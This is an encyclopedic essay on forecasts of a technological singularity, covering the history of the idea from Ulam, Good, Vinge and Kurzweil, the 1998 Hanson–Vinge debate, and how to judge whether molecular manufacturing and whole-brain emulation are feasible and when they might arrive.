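# Feasibility and Motive in Forecasts of a Technological Singularity

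## What a forecast of a technological singularity claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes so fast that it breaks with earlier human history. Forecasters generally expect machines to become more intelligent than any human and to take over designing their successors. The idea began among mathematicians and early computer scientists, spread through science fiction and internet forums, and reached a wide audience with Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies were using the word to describe their own work.

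### Where the idea comes from

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's 1958 memoir of his late fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The remark does not mention intelligent machines.

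The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that many later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this proviso. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

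*The Singularity*, a philosophical study by Chalmers (2010), traces the term "singularity" to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge made the term popular ten years later with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The essay predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

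Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He argued by analogy that rapid change would follow. Natural selection works by trial in the world itself, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

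Kurzweil's version rests on a longer trend. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, explains that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces methods that help to create the next, so progress is exponential. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also devote more resources to it, so the rate of growth itself increases. When one method runs out, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another takes its place. The step about resources concerns what investors and engineers will choose to do, not physics.

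### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and found that most of the discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Chalmers cites a similar division by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who associates accelerating change with Kurzweil, the horizon with Vinge, and the explosion with Good. Writers often combine the three, as Vinge does in his essay, but each can occur without the others.

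Technological change can accelerate without superhuman intelligence. Vinge accepted this, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and said that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. A sudden break can also happen without acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. People barely notice differences between machines that are all far less capable than themselves, so they see a startling jump when machine intelligence crosses the narrow human range, even though the rate of progress has not changed.

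The horizon is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on the observer. In a debate that included the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey argued that people whose intelligence grows will see further ahead, so for them the singularity always stays in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would be right to see it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

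Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be Good's intelligence explosion. Its mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Almost nobody uses the term to mean that anything literally becomes infinite. Vinge denied it outright, and Chalmers reserves that idea for a "very strict" sense of the term, which the laws of physics appear to rule out.

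### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, states such a claim more exactly, using a definition from a 2012 volume by Amnon Eden and colleagues. In this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, defines the hypothesis more narrowly in terms of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, which fixes the quantity in advance.

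The choice of quantity matters because evidence about one may be weak evidence about another. Processor speed is easy to measure, unlike general intelligence, which some philosophers doubt is a single thing. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument. Chalmers also starts by assuming a measure that assigns every system an intelligence value, though he acknowledges that one might question it.

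"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Growth accelerates in absolute terms when each year adds more units than the year before, and in relative terms only when the percentage gain rises as well. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because its percentage gain is constant. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold; if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses, because its percentage rate keeps rising, and it approaches infinity at a finite date. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume something like hyperbolic growth.

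The growth has to continue long enough to cause a break. Chalmers uses "superintelligence" for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Others whom Thorstad cites set the threshold at two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. A few years of rapid improvement, however well documented, fall well short of that, so a forecast needs some reason to expect the improvement to continue.

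### Forecasts, conditional arguments and scenarios

Some forecasts say that an event will happen by a certain time. Good's was "within the twentieth century", and Vinge's was between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers lists others, including Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021 and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2030. A dated forecast is wrong if the date passes without the event, provided that everyone can agree on what would have counted.

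Chalmers argues that if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, human-level AI will come, followed by more capable systems and then superintelligence. He expects the first step "within centuries" and each of the others "within decades" of the one before. He would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one-half. A critic would have to show that a premise is false or that the steps do not follow, because the absence of human-level AI in 2030 would not contradict the argument.

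A scenario describes one way things could go, and a careful writer may offer several that contradict each other. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge called inconsistency "a natural characteristic of scenarios" and used them to work out which signs to watch for. In one, an analyst in 2050 explains that the singularity never came because the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every attempt at a really large system ends in a fiasco. Vinge then asked how people in 1998 might tell which future they were heading for. He would bet on the fiascos if programming stayed deterministic, but thought the singularity more likely if engineers of very large systems turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. A scenario of this kind is useful because it suggests such signs, even when its author gives it no probability.

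### Capacity, motivation and circumstances

Chalmers says that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition relies on a principle, given in a footnote, that someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. Defeaters can therefore be motivational or situational. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or deliberate prevention, as when people decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back.

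Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. If people lack the ability to build such machines, his argument has failed rather than been defeated. He admits that the border is blurred, since a shortage of resources might be an unfavourable circumstance or might show that people never had the capacity.

A forecaster who drops the condition and says that a singularity *will* happen has to defend claims about capacity, motivation and circumstances, as well as the date if there is one. Support for these claims can be uneven, as Vinge's 1993 essay shows. He supported the claim about motivation by arguing that competition would defeat any ban, but he later became gloomier about circumstances, and in 1998 he called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario".

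Vinge reported disagreement about hardware capacity. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, which meant 2002 to 2032, close to his own window. One minority believed that the largest machines were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually suppose, which could leave the hardware as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If capacity doubles every two years, the seven orders of magnitude between the two minority estimates amount to roughly 46 years, almost twice the length of Vinge's window. He acknowledged that if the most pessimistic group was right, there might never be a singularity. His dates therefore depended on a choice between estimates that the evidence of the time could not settle.

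### The 1998 debate on Vinge's concept

The economist Robin Hanson tried to find out how much of this Vinge would defend. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined anything closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum popular with technological optimists.

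Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither of which specifies a speed. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that, given a billion years, our descendants may well build superhuman AI and live in a world that is very hard for us to picture. He found Vinge's view radical because of its timing, with superhuman machines in a few decades and a transformed world a few years after that. He asked for an analysis that would support this timing and found only an analogy with evolution, which he tried to turn into a testable claim that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved. He raised two difficulties with this claim.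 Economic growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Computers had also become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, another participant, replied that computers might still contribute too little of the world's total thinking to affect growth, and that their influence would become visible once they passed some threshold. Hanson answered that even then, existing trends might produce a doubling every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's story. Finney's reply explains why the historical record need not count against Vinge's claim, but it also means that a record from before the threshold cannot support it.

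Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but that the debate could not progress in its existing form. He wrote that Vinge's statements were too abstract for anyone to find them correct or flawed, and that they needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Hanson replied that this was why he wanted Vinge in the debate. If Vinge could not or would not fill in the details, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

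Yudkowsky offered the most specific model in the debate. In it, computers of human ability take over the design of computers and need two years of work to double their speed. The faster machines do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Hanson asked whose computing power was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, then hardware should have improved faster as the population tripled after 1930, but the rate of improvement had not risen to match. If it was only the part that went into hardware research, then doubling the number of researchers next year ought to halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that the endless doubling was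 not justified as an actual scenario.

In *Singularity*, his main reply to the list, sent on 16 September, Vinge (1998) restated the two claims, said that they left the form of the future open, and divided the possibilities into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" (a sudden one) and a "soft takeoff" (a gradual one). He called it foolish to bet, but ranked a very hard takeoff through networks of many small devices first, and a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of software second. Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and was not willing to elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon or how fast they would come.

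That verdict is right about Vinge's argument but somewhat harsh toward Vinge himself. He had given a reason for expecting a rapid transition, though only an analogy, and had called the speed a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not part of the concept. He had listed signs that would show he was wrong. He said he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, and that over the years he had come to find views like Hanson's on the intelligibility of superhuman minds more plausible. He also warned that his own sympathy for the idea should make him careful. Still, in his 1993 essay he had given a range of years for the event and wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterward, so it was fair to ask for his reasoning behind those numbers.

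### The word in 2026

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, now rarely use the term "singularity", according to AISafety.info. Some company leaders have adopted it. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had said much the same, adding that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

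Altman's and Musk's statements are about the present, so there is no predicted date to check them against, and whether they are true depends almost entirely on what "singularity" means. Being superhuman at many things falls short of Good's standard, which was superiority in *all* intellectual activities. Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, an even lower standard. Damien Sullivan pointed out in the 1998 debate that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. Axios reported that the industry had not yet met the stricter test of recursive self-improvement with minimal human guidance, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure needed to train new models.

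## What it takes to show that a predicted technology is feasible

A forecast of a singularity usually depends on technologies that nobody has built yet, so its author needs a reason to think they can exist. The word "feasible" can mean four things. Physical possibility means only that no law of nature forbids the technology. Engineering feasibility means that people could build it with methods they already have or can foresee in some detail. Affordability means that they could build it at a cost somebody could bear. The fourth and most demanding meaning is that they could do so by a particular date.

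A calculation may be enough to show that a predicted technology is physically possible, but each further claim needs its own evidence. Engineering feasibility requires a design whose parts exist, or resemble parts that exist, and a way to make and join them. Affordability depends on quantities such as the number of parts, the time each takes to make and the proportion that fail. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs a rate of progress and a reason to think the rate will hold through problems nobody has met yet.

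The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann draws the first of these distinctions in *If and Then* (2007). He separates what does not contradict the laws of nature from what humans can build, and complains that promoters of nanotechnology treat the two as the same. He compares this to a mistake the logician Alasdair Urquhart found in the philosophy of mind, where writers reason about machines that exist only in a mathematical sense. One such machine would be a table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand, the table would need up to 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

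### From a working device to a date

Nordmann found an example of a weaker claim used in place of a stronger one in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–machine interfaces. These devices let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes, users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006, and at "a similar rate of progress" the devices might match natural speech by 2020.

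The two figures support the engineering claim that patients could use the equipment to spell slowly, but they hardly support the 2020 date. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits at the workshop's eight bits a letter. If the devices' speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have matched speech in about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, it would have reached only about 173 bits, or 22 letters, a minute in 2020. Both curves fit the two data points, but neither would first reach the speed of speech in 2020.

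Nordmann also doubted that there was any trend to extend. He explained in a later magazine article, *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking. To remove that burden, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes. Later work supports him on this point, though the devices improved more than his tone suggested they would. In 2023, two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. The implants picked up the patients' attempts to move their mouths and tongues, so the researchers did not need a theory of thought.

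The workshop's habit of expecting exponential growth came from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann points out that the semiconductor industry adopted this law as its plan and spent vast sums on keeping to it. Other fields have no such plan, and they may have a bottleneck that a projection of exponential growth leaves out. For example, a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood than older equipment could. But doctors already had more physiological data than they could put to good use, and they cannot turn the new measurements into early diagnoses without great advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology.

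### If and then

Nordmann mainly criticized a habit of argument that he called "if and then". A writer begins with something that might happen, stops treating it as uncertain, and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. One of Nordmann's examples is molecular manufacturing, the proposed construction of products by molecular machines. The argument is that if it were achievable within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare for an age of global abundance. The physicist Richard Jones discussed the same example on his blog, where *Against nanoethics* describes the move from "if" to "then" as the central trick of speculative ethics.

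Nordmann uses research on ageing as an example. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when people go from this to accusing anyone who doubts the research of already being complicit in murder. The accusers assume that the research will succeed, which is what the doubters question.

He contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He thinks speculative ethics skips this first step and wastes scarce ethical attention on futures that may never come, while technologies already in use go unexamined.

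Kurzweil's forecast is easier to criticize than most. In the conference abstract *Googling the Future*, Horner notes that Kurzweil writes that the singularity "will" happen, rather than "may", and ignores the factors that limit the growth of technology. Horner also calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent", but this does not follow, because a forecaster who states the conditions and the uncertainty is not deceiving anyone, even if the forecast fails.

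Nordmann also overreaches in his treatment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and compares it with creationists' demand for equal treatment. Bostrom did call the assumption that AI is impossible or thousands of years away "at least as unwarranted" as its opposite. But he concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and a modest probability is enough to justify that.

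The philosopher Rebecca Roache built her reply to Nordmann on this kind of reasoning. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, science would progress without ethical guidance, and ethics would lose some of its most important projects. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, even if the problem was neither current nor likely. A sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely. For example, if there is a one in a hundred chance of losing 1,000 units of something valuable, it is worth giving up as much as 10 units to remove the risk.

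Waiting for proof can also leave too little time to prepare. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, makes this argument about AI, where a company can send a new model to billions of people in a software update. He thinks early work is especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, deployment could quickly follow discovery, the outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over them. His example is discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers showed early on that careless use would produce predictable biases, and he believes their warnings are one reason the harm has been smaller than the literature suggested it might be.

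Lazar restricts the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Within it, he asks what dangers and opportunities a plausible extension of today's systems would bring, without trying to predict what will happen. This answers much of Nordmann's complaint, because Lazar treats the extension as hypothetical throughout.

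Roache and Lazar show that it can be wise to prepare for a technology before anyone has shown that it is feasible, but their argument does not make the technology any more feasible. The calculation above also depends on the assumed chance of one in a hundred. If the true chance is one in a million, the same precaution is worth only a thousandth of a unit, so anyone deciding how much to spend still needs the evidence about feasibility that Nordmann asks for.

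### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a way of arguing about future technology without predicting when it will arrive, which he calls exploratory engineering. The fullest example is his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. An exploratory engineer asks what known physical law would let people build if they had better tools, and tries to establish a lower limit on what is possible by showing that a machine with at least a certain capability could exist. Finding a much better design later, or deciding not to build the machine, would not make that claim false.

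Nobody can build and test such a design yet, so the engineer has to allow for mistakes in other ways. The design should be simple enough to analyse, avoid unsettled science and leave wide margins. If an estimate of friction could be wrong by a factor of ten, the machine has to work at ten times the estimated friction. It does not have to be cheap or efficient, since it is not competing with anything.

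Spaceflight is the standard precedent. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rockets built around the equation Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, a rocket must therefore weigh about nine and a half times as much full as empty. Such a rocket is hard to build but plainly not absurd, and engineers can reduce the ratio by dropping empty stages on the way up. Nobody could have predicted from the equation that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957, or that two governments would pay for a race.

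The method is limited as a guide to engineering because a calculation may show that a machine would be stable and work once built, even when nobody knows what steps would lead to it from present tools. Drexler discussed possible routes, but they were much less certain than his analysis of the finished machines.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the singularity is compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survive long enough, but he doubts that it will happen by 2045, or even by 2300. He prefers to ask which easier questions researchers would have to answer first, and he thought many of those were still open. He also thinks that the lack of a known objection is a weaker argument the further away the goal is, because there is more time for an unexpected objection to turn up.

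If forced to guess, Aaronson would have put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this was also a date, with no better support than Kurzweil's. The timing of research breakthroughs is very hard to predict, and a problem that nobody knows how to solve will feel distant even when it is not. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. Not knowing how to solve a problem is therefore a reason for wide uncertainty, in both directions, about when it will be solved. Aaronson had partly allowed for this by mentioning possible "black swans", or rare surprises, but his central guess was still very distant.

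### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler applied exploratory engineering to molecular manufacturing. Machines of molecular size would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places to build products with almost every atom where the designer wanted it. Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and it became important to forecasts of a singularity. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to travel through the bloodstream, repair the body and scan the brain from within.

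Living cells are the best evidence that something like molecular manufacturing is possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a sequence of instructions and joins amino acids in the corresponding order. So physics permits programmable molecular machines that make other molecules. Drexler's mature designs went well beyond this, with stiff, often diamond-like structures that would work in a vacuum and at high speed.

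The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked these designs in *Scientific American* in 2001. He had two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He argued that a machine would have to control all the atoms near the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for that many manipulators because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atom being moved might bond to the manipulator and fail to come off.

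Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. Smalley accepted this but asked what would replace the fingers. Something like an enzyme would need water, he argued, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern industry. Drexler replied that his machines would not use enzymes and would instead move reactive molecules into position mechanically, much as a conveyor moves parts in a factory. Smalley did not believe that mechanical pushing could make two molecules react in the intended way, because a reaction depends on the motion of many atoms at once.

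Drexler had the stronger argument in the first exchange, because an argument against all molecular assembly would also rule out the ribosome. On the second question, Drexler could not provide what Smalley asked for. The ribosome shows that enzyme-like machines can assemble proteins in water, but it is weak evidence that machines could assemble diamond in a vacuum. Smalley, however, could not point to a law of nature that forbids such machines. By the end they were disagreeing about engineering, and neither had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

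In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, though these only rested on the surface. In 2003, the same year as the letters, a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. Silicon atoms in a crystal are strongly bonded, so this experiment answered the sticky-fingers objection for at least one element on one surface, though it was still a very long way from a factory.

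In a 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, the US National Research Council addressed a question from Congress about whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was technically feasible. The committee did not declare the idea impossible, but said that although people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, they could not reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiency the systems would eventually achieve. It also could not identify the best path of research. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them with the theory.

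These quantities matter because the number of atoms is so large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that placed one atom a second would need more than 10¹⁵ years to make a gram of diamond, and one that placed a million a second would still need over a billion years. Any useful factory would therefore need an enormous number of machines working in parallel, and it would probably have to use such machines to make more of them. Even if only one atom in a million ends up in the wrong place, a part with a billion atoms contains a thousand mistakes. A laboratory demonstration with a handful of atoms does not test whether machines can work in parallel on this scale, build more machines, or keep errors rare enough for large parts.

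By the mid-2020s, researchers could do considerably more with single atoms. Some groups used microscope tips to pattern silicon surfaces and place phosphorus atoms for experimental quantum processors. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, which works on mechanically guided chemistry, reported an "inverted" arrangement in which specially made molecules sit on a silicon surface and the microscope's tip is the workpiece. Researchers can use the molecules to see the tip's atomic structure, which is usually unknown, and to remove hydrogen atoms from it repeatedly. This is the kind of controlled reaction that Smalley doubted was possible, though again on a very small scale.

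Chemists and biologists made faster progress with softer materials. They can fold DNA into designed shapes and moving parts, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed protein design as a first step, so his supporters can reasonably count this as progress on one of his routes. But most of these structures assemble themselves in water, and the steps from there to stiff machinery in a vacuum are as uncertain as they were for the committee in 2006.

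### The argument from brain emulation

Brain emulation would copy a mind that already works, so its builders would not need a theory of intelligence. One of Chalmers's two main arguments that human-level AI will come relies on emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

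Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart or the liver do. He defends the last premise by defining an emulation as a system that reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour and, for this argument, measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He can then set aside the objection of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a perfect simulation might still lack a mind, because a system that behaved intelligently would change the world whether or not it understood anything.

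Others deny that a computer could reproduce the behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that if such processes occur in brains, people might build them into artificial systems, and that his argument does not require an ordinary computer. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects the brain's behaviour, though he sees little evidence for it and considers the question open.

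Only the premise about capacity bears on forecasts. Chalmers supports it by saying that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so they can simulate any machine made of such processes. But this establishes only physical possibility, because it ignores how much computation the simulation would take. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam observes that an exact treatment of atoms and molecules means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is so hard for more than a few electrons that nobody tries, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. A practical emulation would have to leave out most of the physics, and its builders would have to know which parts they could safely omit.

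Chalmers bases the words "before long" on a trend. People are gradually learning more about biological machines and getting better at simulating them, and he sees no limit to this progress. Because he allows centuries, the premise is much easier to accept than Kurzweil's version. It is still a judgment about a trend, and the argument from microphysics does not strengthen it.

Chalmers's second argument has a similar gap. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Evolution's success is good evidence that intelligence is physically possible. But Chalmers acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat, and either would make its success a poor guide to how long engineers would take.

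### What an emulation would require

In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea of emulating a brain into a list of engineering problems. Researchers would first have to preserve a brain and scan it in enough detail to see its connections. They would then need software to trace the cells through the images, identify the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and estimate the strength of each one. Finally, they would need a computer with enough memory and speed to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings for it to act in.

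The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on the level of detail required. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels, from a model of the brain's large functional parts down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll, most participants at their workshop expected an emulation to need something between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also includes the chemistry inside the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the simpler end of that range and 10²⁵ at the more detailed end. If the behaviour of single molecules mattered, it would take about 10⁴³.

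The range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ is as wide as the gap between the minority estimates at the 1992 workshop Vinge described, so dates based on hardware are similarly uncertain. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. That is enough for the simplest version by the roadmap's figures, but a computer that runs standard calculations at this speed may be much slower at passing signals among billions of simulated neurons.

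Naam begins his discussion of uploading with a hardware estimate. An IBM supercomputer with 147,456 processors had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's brain, at about one six-hundredth of natural speed. (He credits the Blue Brain project, but a separate group at IBM ran the simulation.) He takes a human brain to have a hundred billion neurons, about 60 times as many. Simulating that many at full speed would require a computer about 37,500 times more powerful. He assumes that computers speed up by a factor of 100 every ten years, at which rate this would take about 23 years. He concludes that a suitable machine should be on sale by about 2035 to 2040.

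Naam then explains that that machine would also need a wiring diagram. The best scanners that work on living people cannot resolve anything smaller than about 10,000 neurons or 10 million synapses, and he saw no sign that they would reach single synapses within a century. Electron microscopes can image single synapses, but only by destroying the brain. His friend Kenneth Hayworth stiffened brain tissue with plastic, cut it into slices 30 nanometres thick and imaged them with pixels 5 nanometres across. A newer system burned away layers only 5 nanometres thick.

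This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to be uploaded, but much less for a forecast of a singularity. Researchers who want one human-level AI need only one brain, which can come from someone who has already died. For them, the harder problem is the volume of tissue.

Naam's objection about detail applies in both cases. The neurons in the IBM simulation added up their inputs and fired. They had no receptors for drugs or for the brain's own chemical messengers, so he asks whether such a brain could respond to an antidepressant or get drunk. He suspects that the simulated neurons are too simple, because even an amoeba, which is smaller and simpler than a neuron, hunts and remembers where it found food. The model also left out glial cells, which were once thought only to support neurons but also play a part in cognition. And neurons can influence their neighbours through electric fields,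 even when no synapse connects them.

None of this proves that an emulation needs such details. Naam himself believes uploading is possible and notes that engineers simulate bridges accurately without simulating every molecule. He expects people to learn which details matter only by trying, and thinks early uploads may have slight behavioral faults that look like mental illness or are too subtle to notice.

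### How far brain mapping has come

Researchers have since mapped much larger pieces of brain at the level of single synapses. The resulting wiring diagrams are called connectomes.

| What researchers mapped | Year of publication | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Whole brain of a fruit-fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
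| Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | about 139,000 | over 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | over 80,000 | about 523 million |
| Human brain, for comparison | not mapped | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more |

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the adult fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google described a sample of human cortex that measured about a cubic millimetre and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole brain has a volume of around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate it would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Even for a mouse, whose brain is more than two thousand times smaller, published estimates for a full connectome run to billions of dollars. Cheaper methods are being developed. In 2025, researchers in Austria and at Google traced connections with ordinary light microscopes by first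 swelling the tissue to many times its size. This method also destroys the tissue.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the worm's diagram for forty years but still struggle to build a model that behaves like the animal. The diagram does not show how strong each connection is, or often even whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It also leaves out the chemicals that change how whole circuits work. Researchers have to record living neurons to fill in these missing details. The mouse project recorded about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, then mapped the same piece of tissue.

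The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, revisits the 2008 roadmap and divides the work into recording activity, mapping connections and building models. It compares the worm, the fly, the zebrafish larva, the mouse and the human. Mapping has advanced quickly, but in mammals researchers can record only a small fraction of the brain's neurons at once. They therefore lack the measurements needed to make the models faithful copies.

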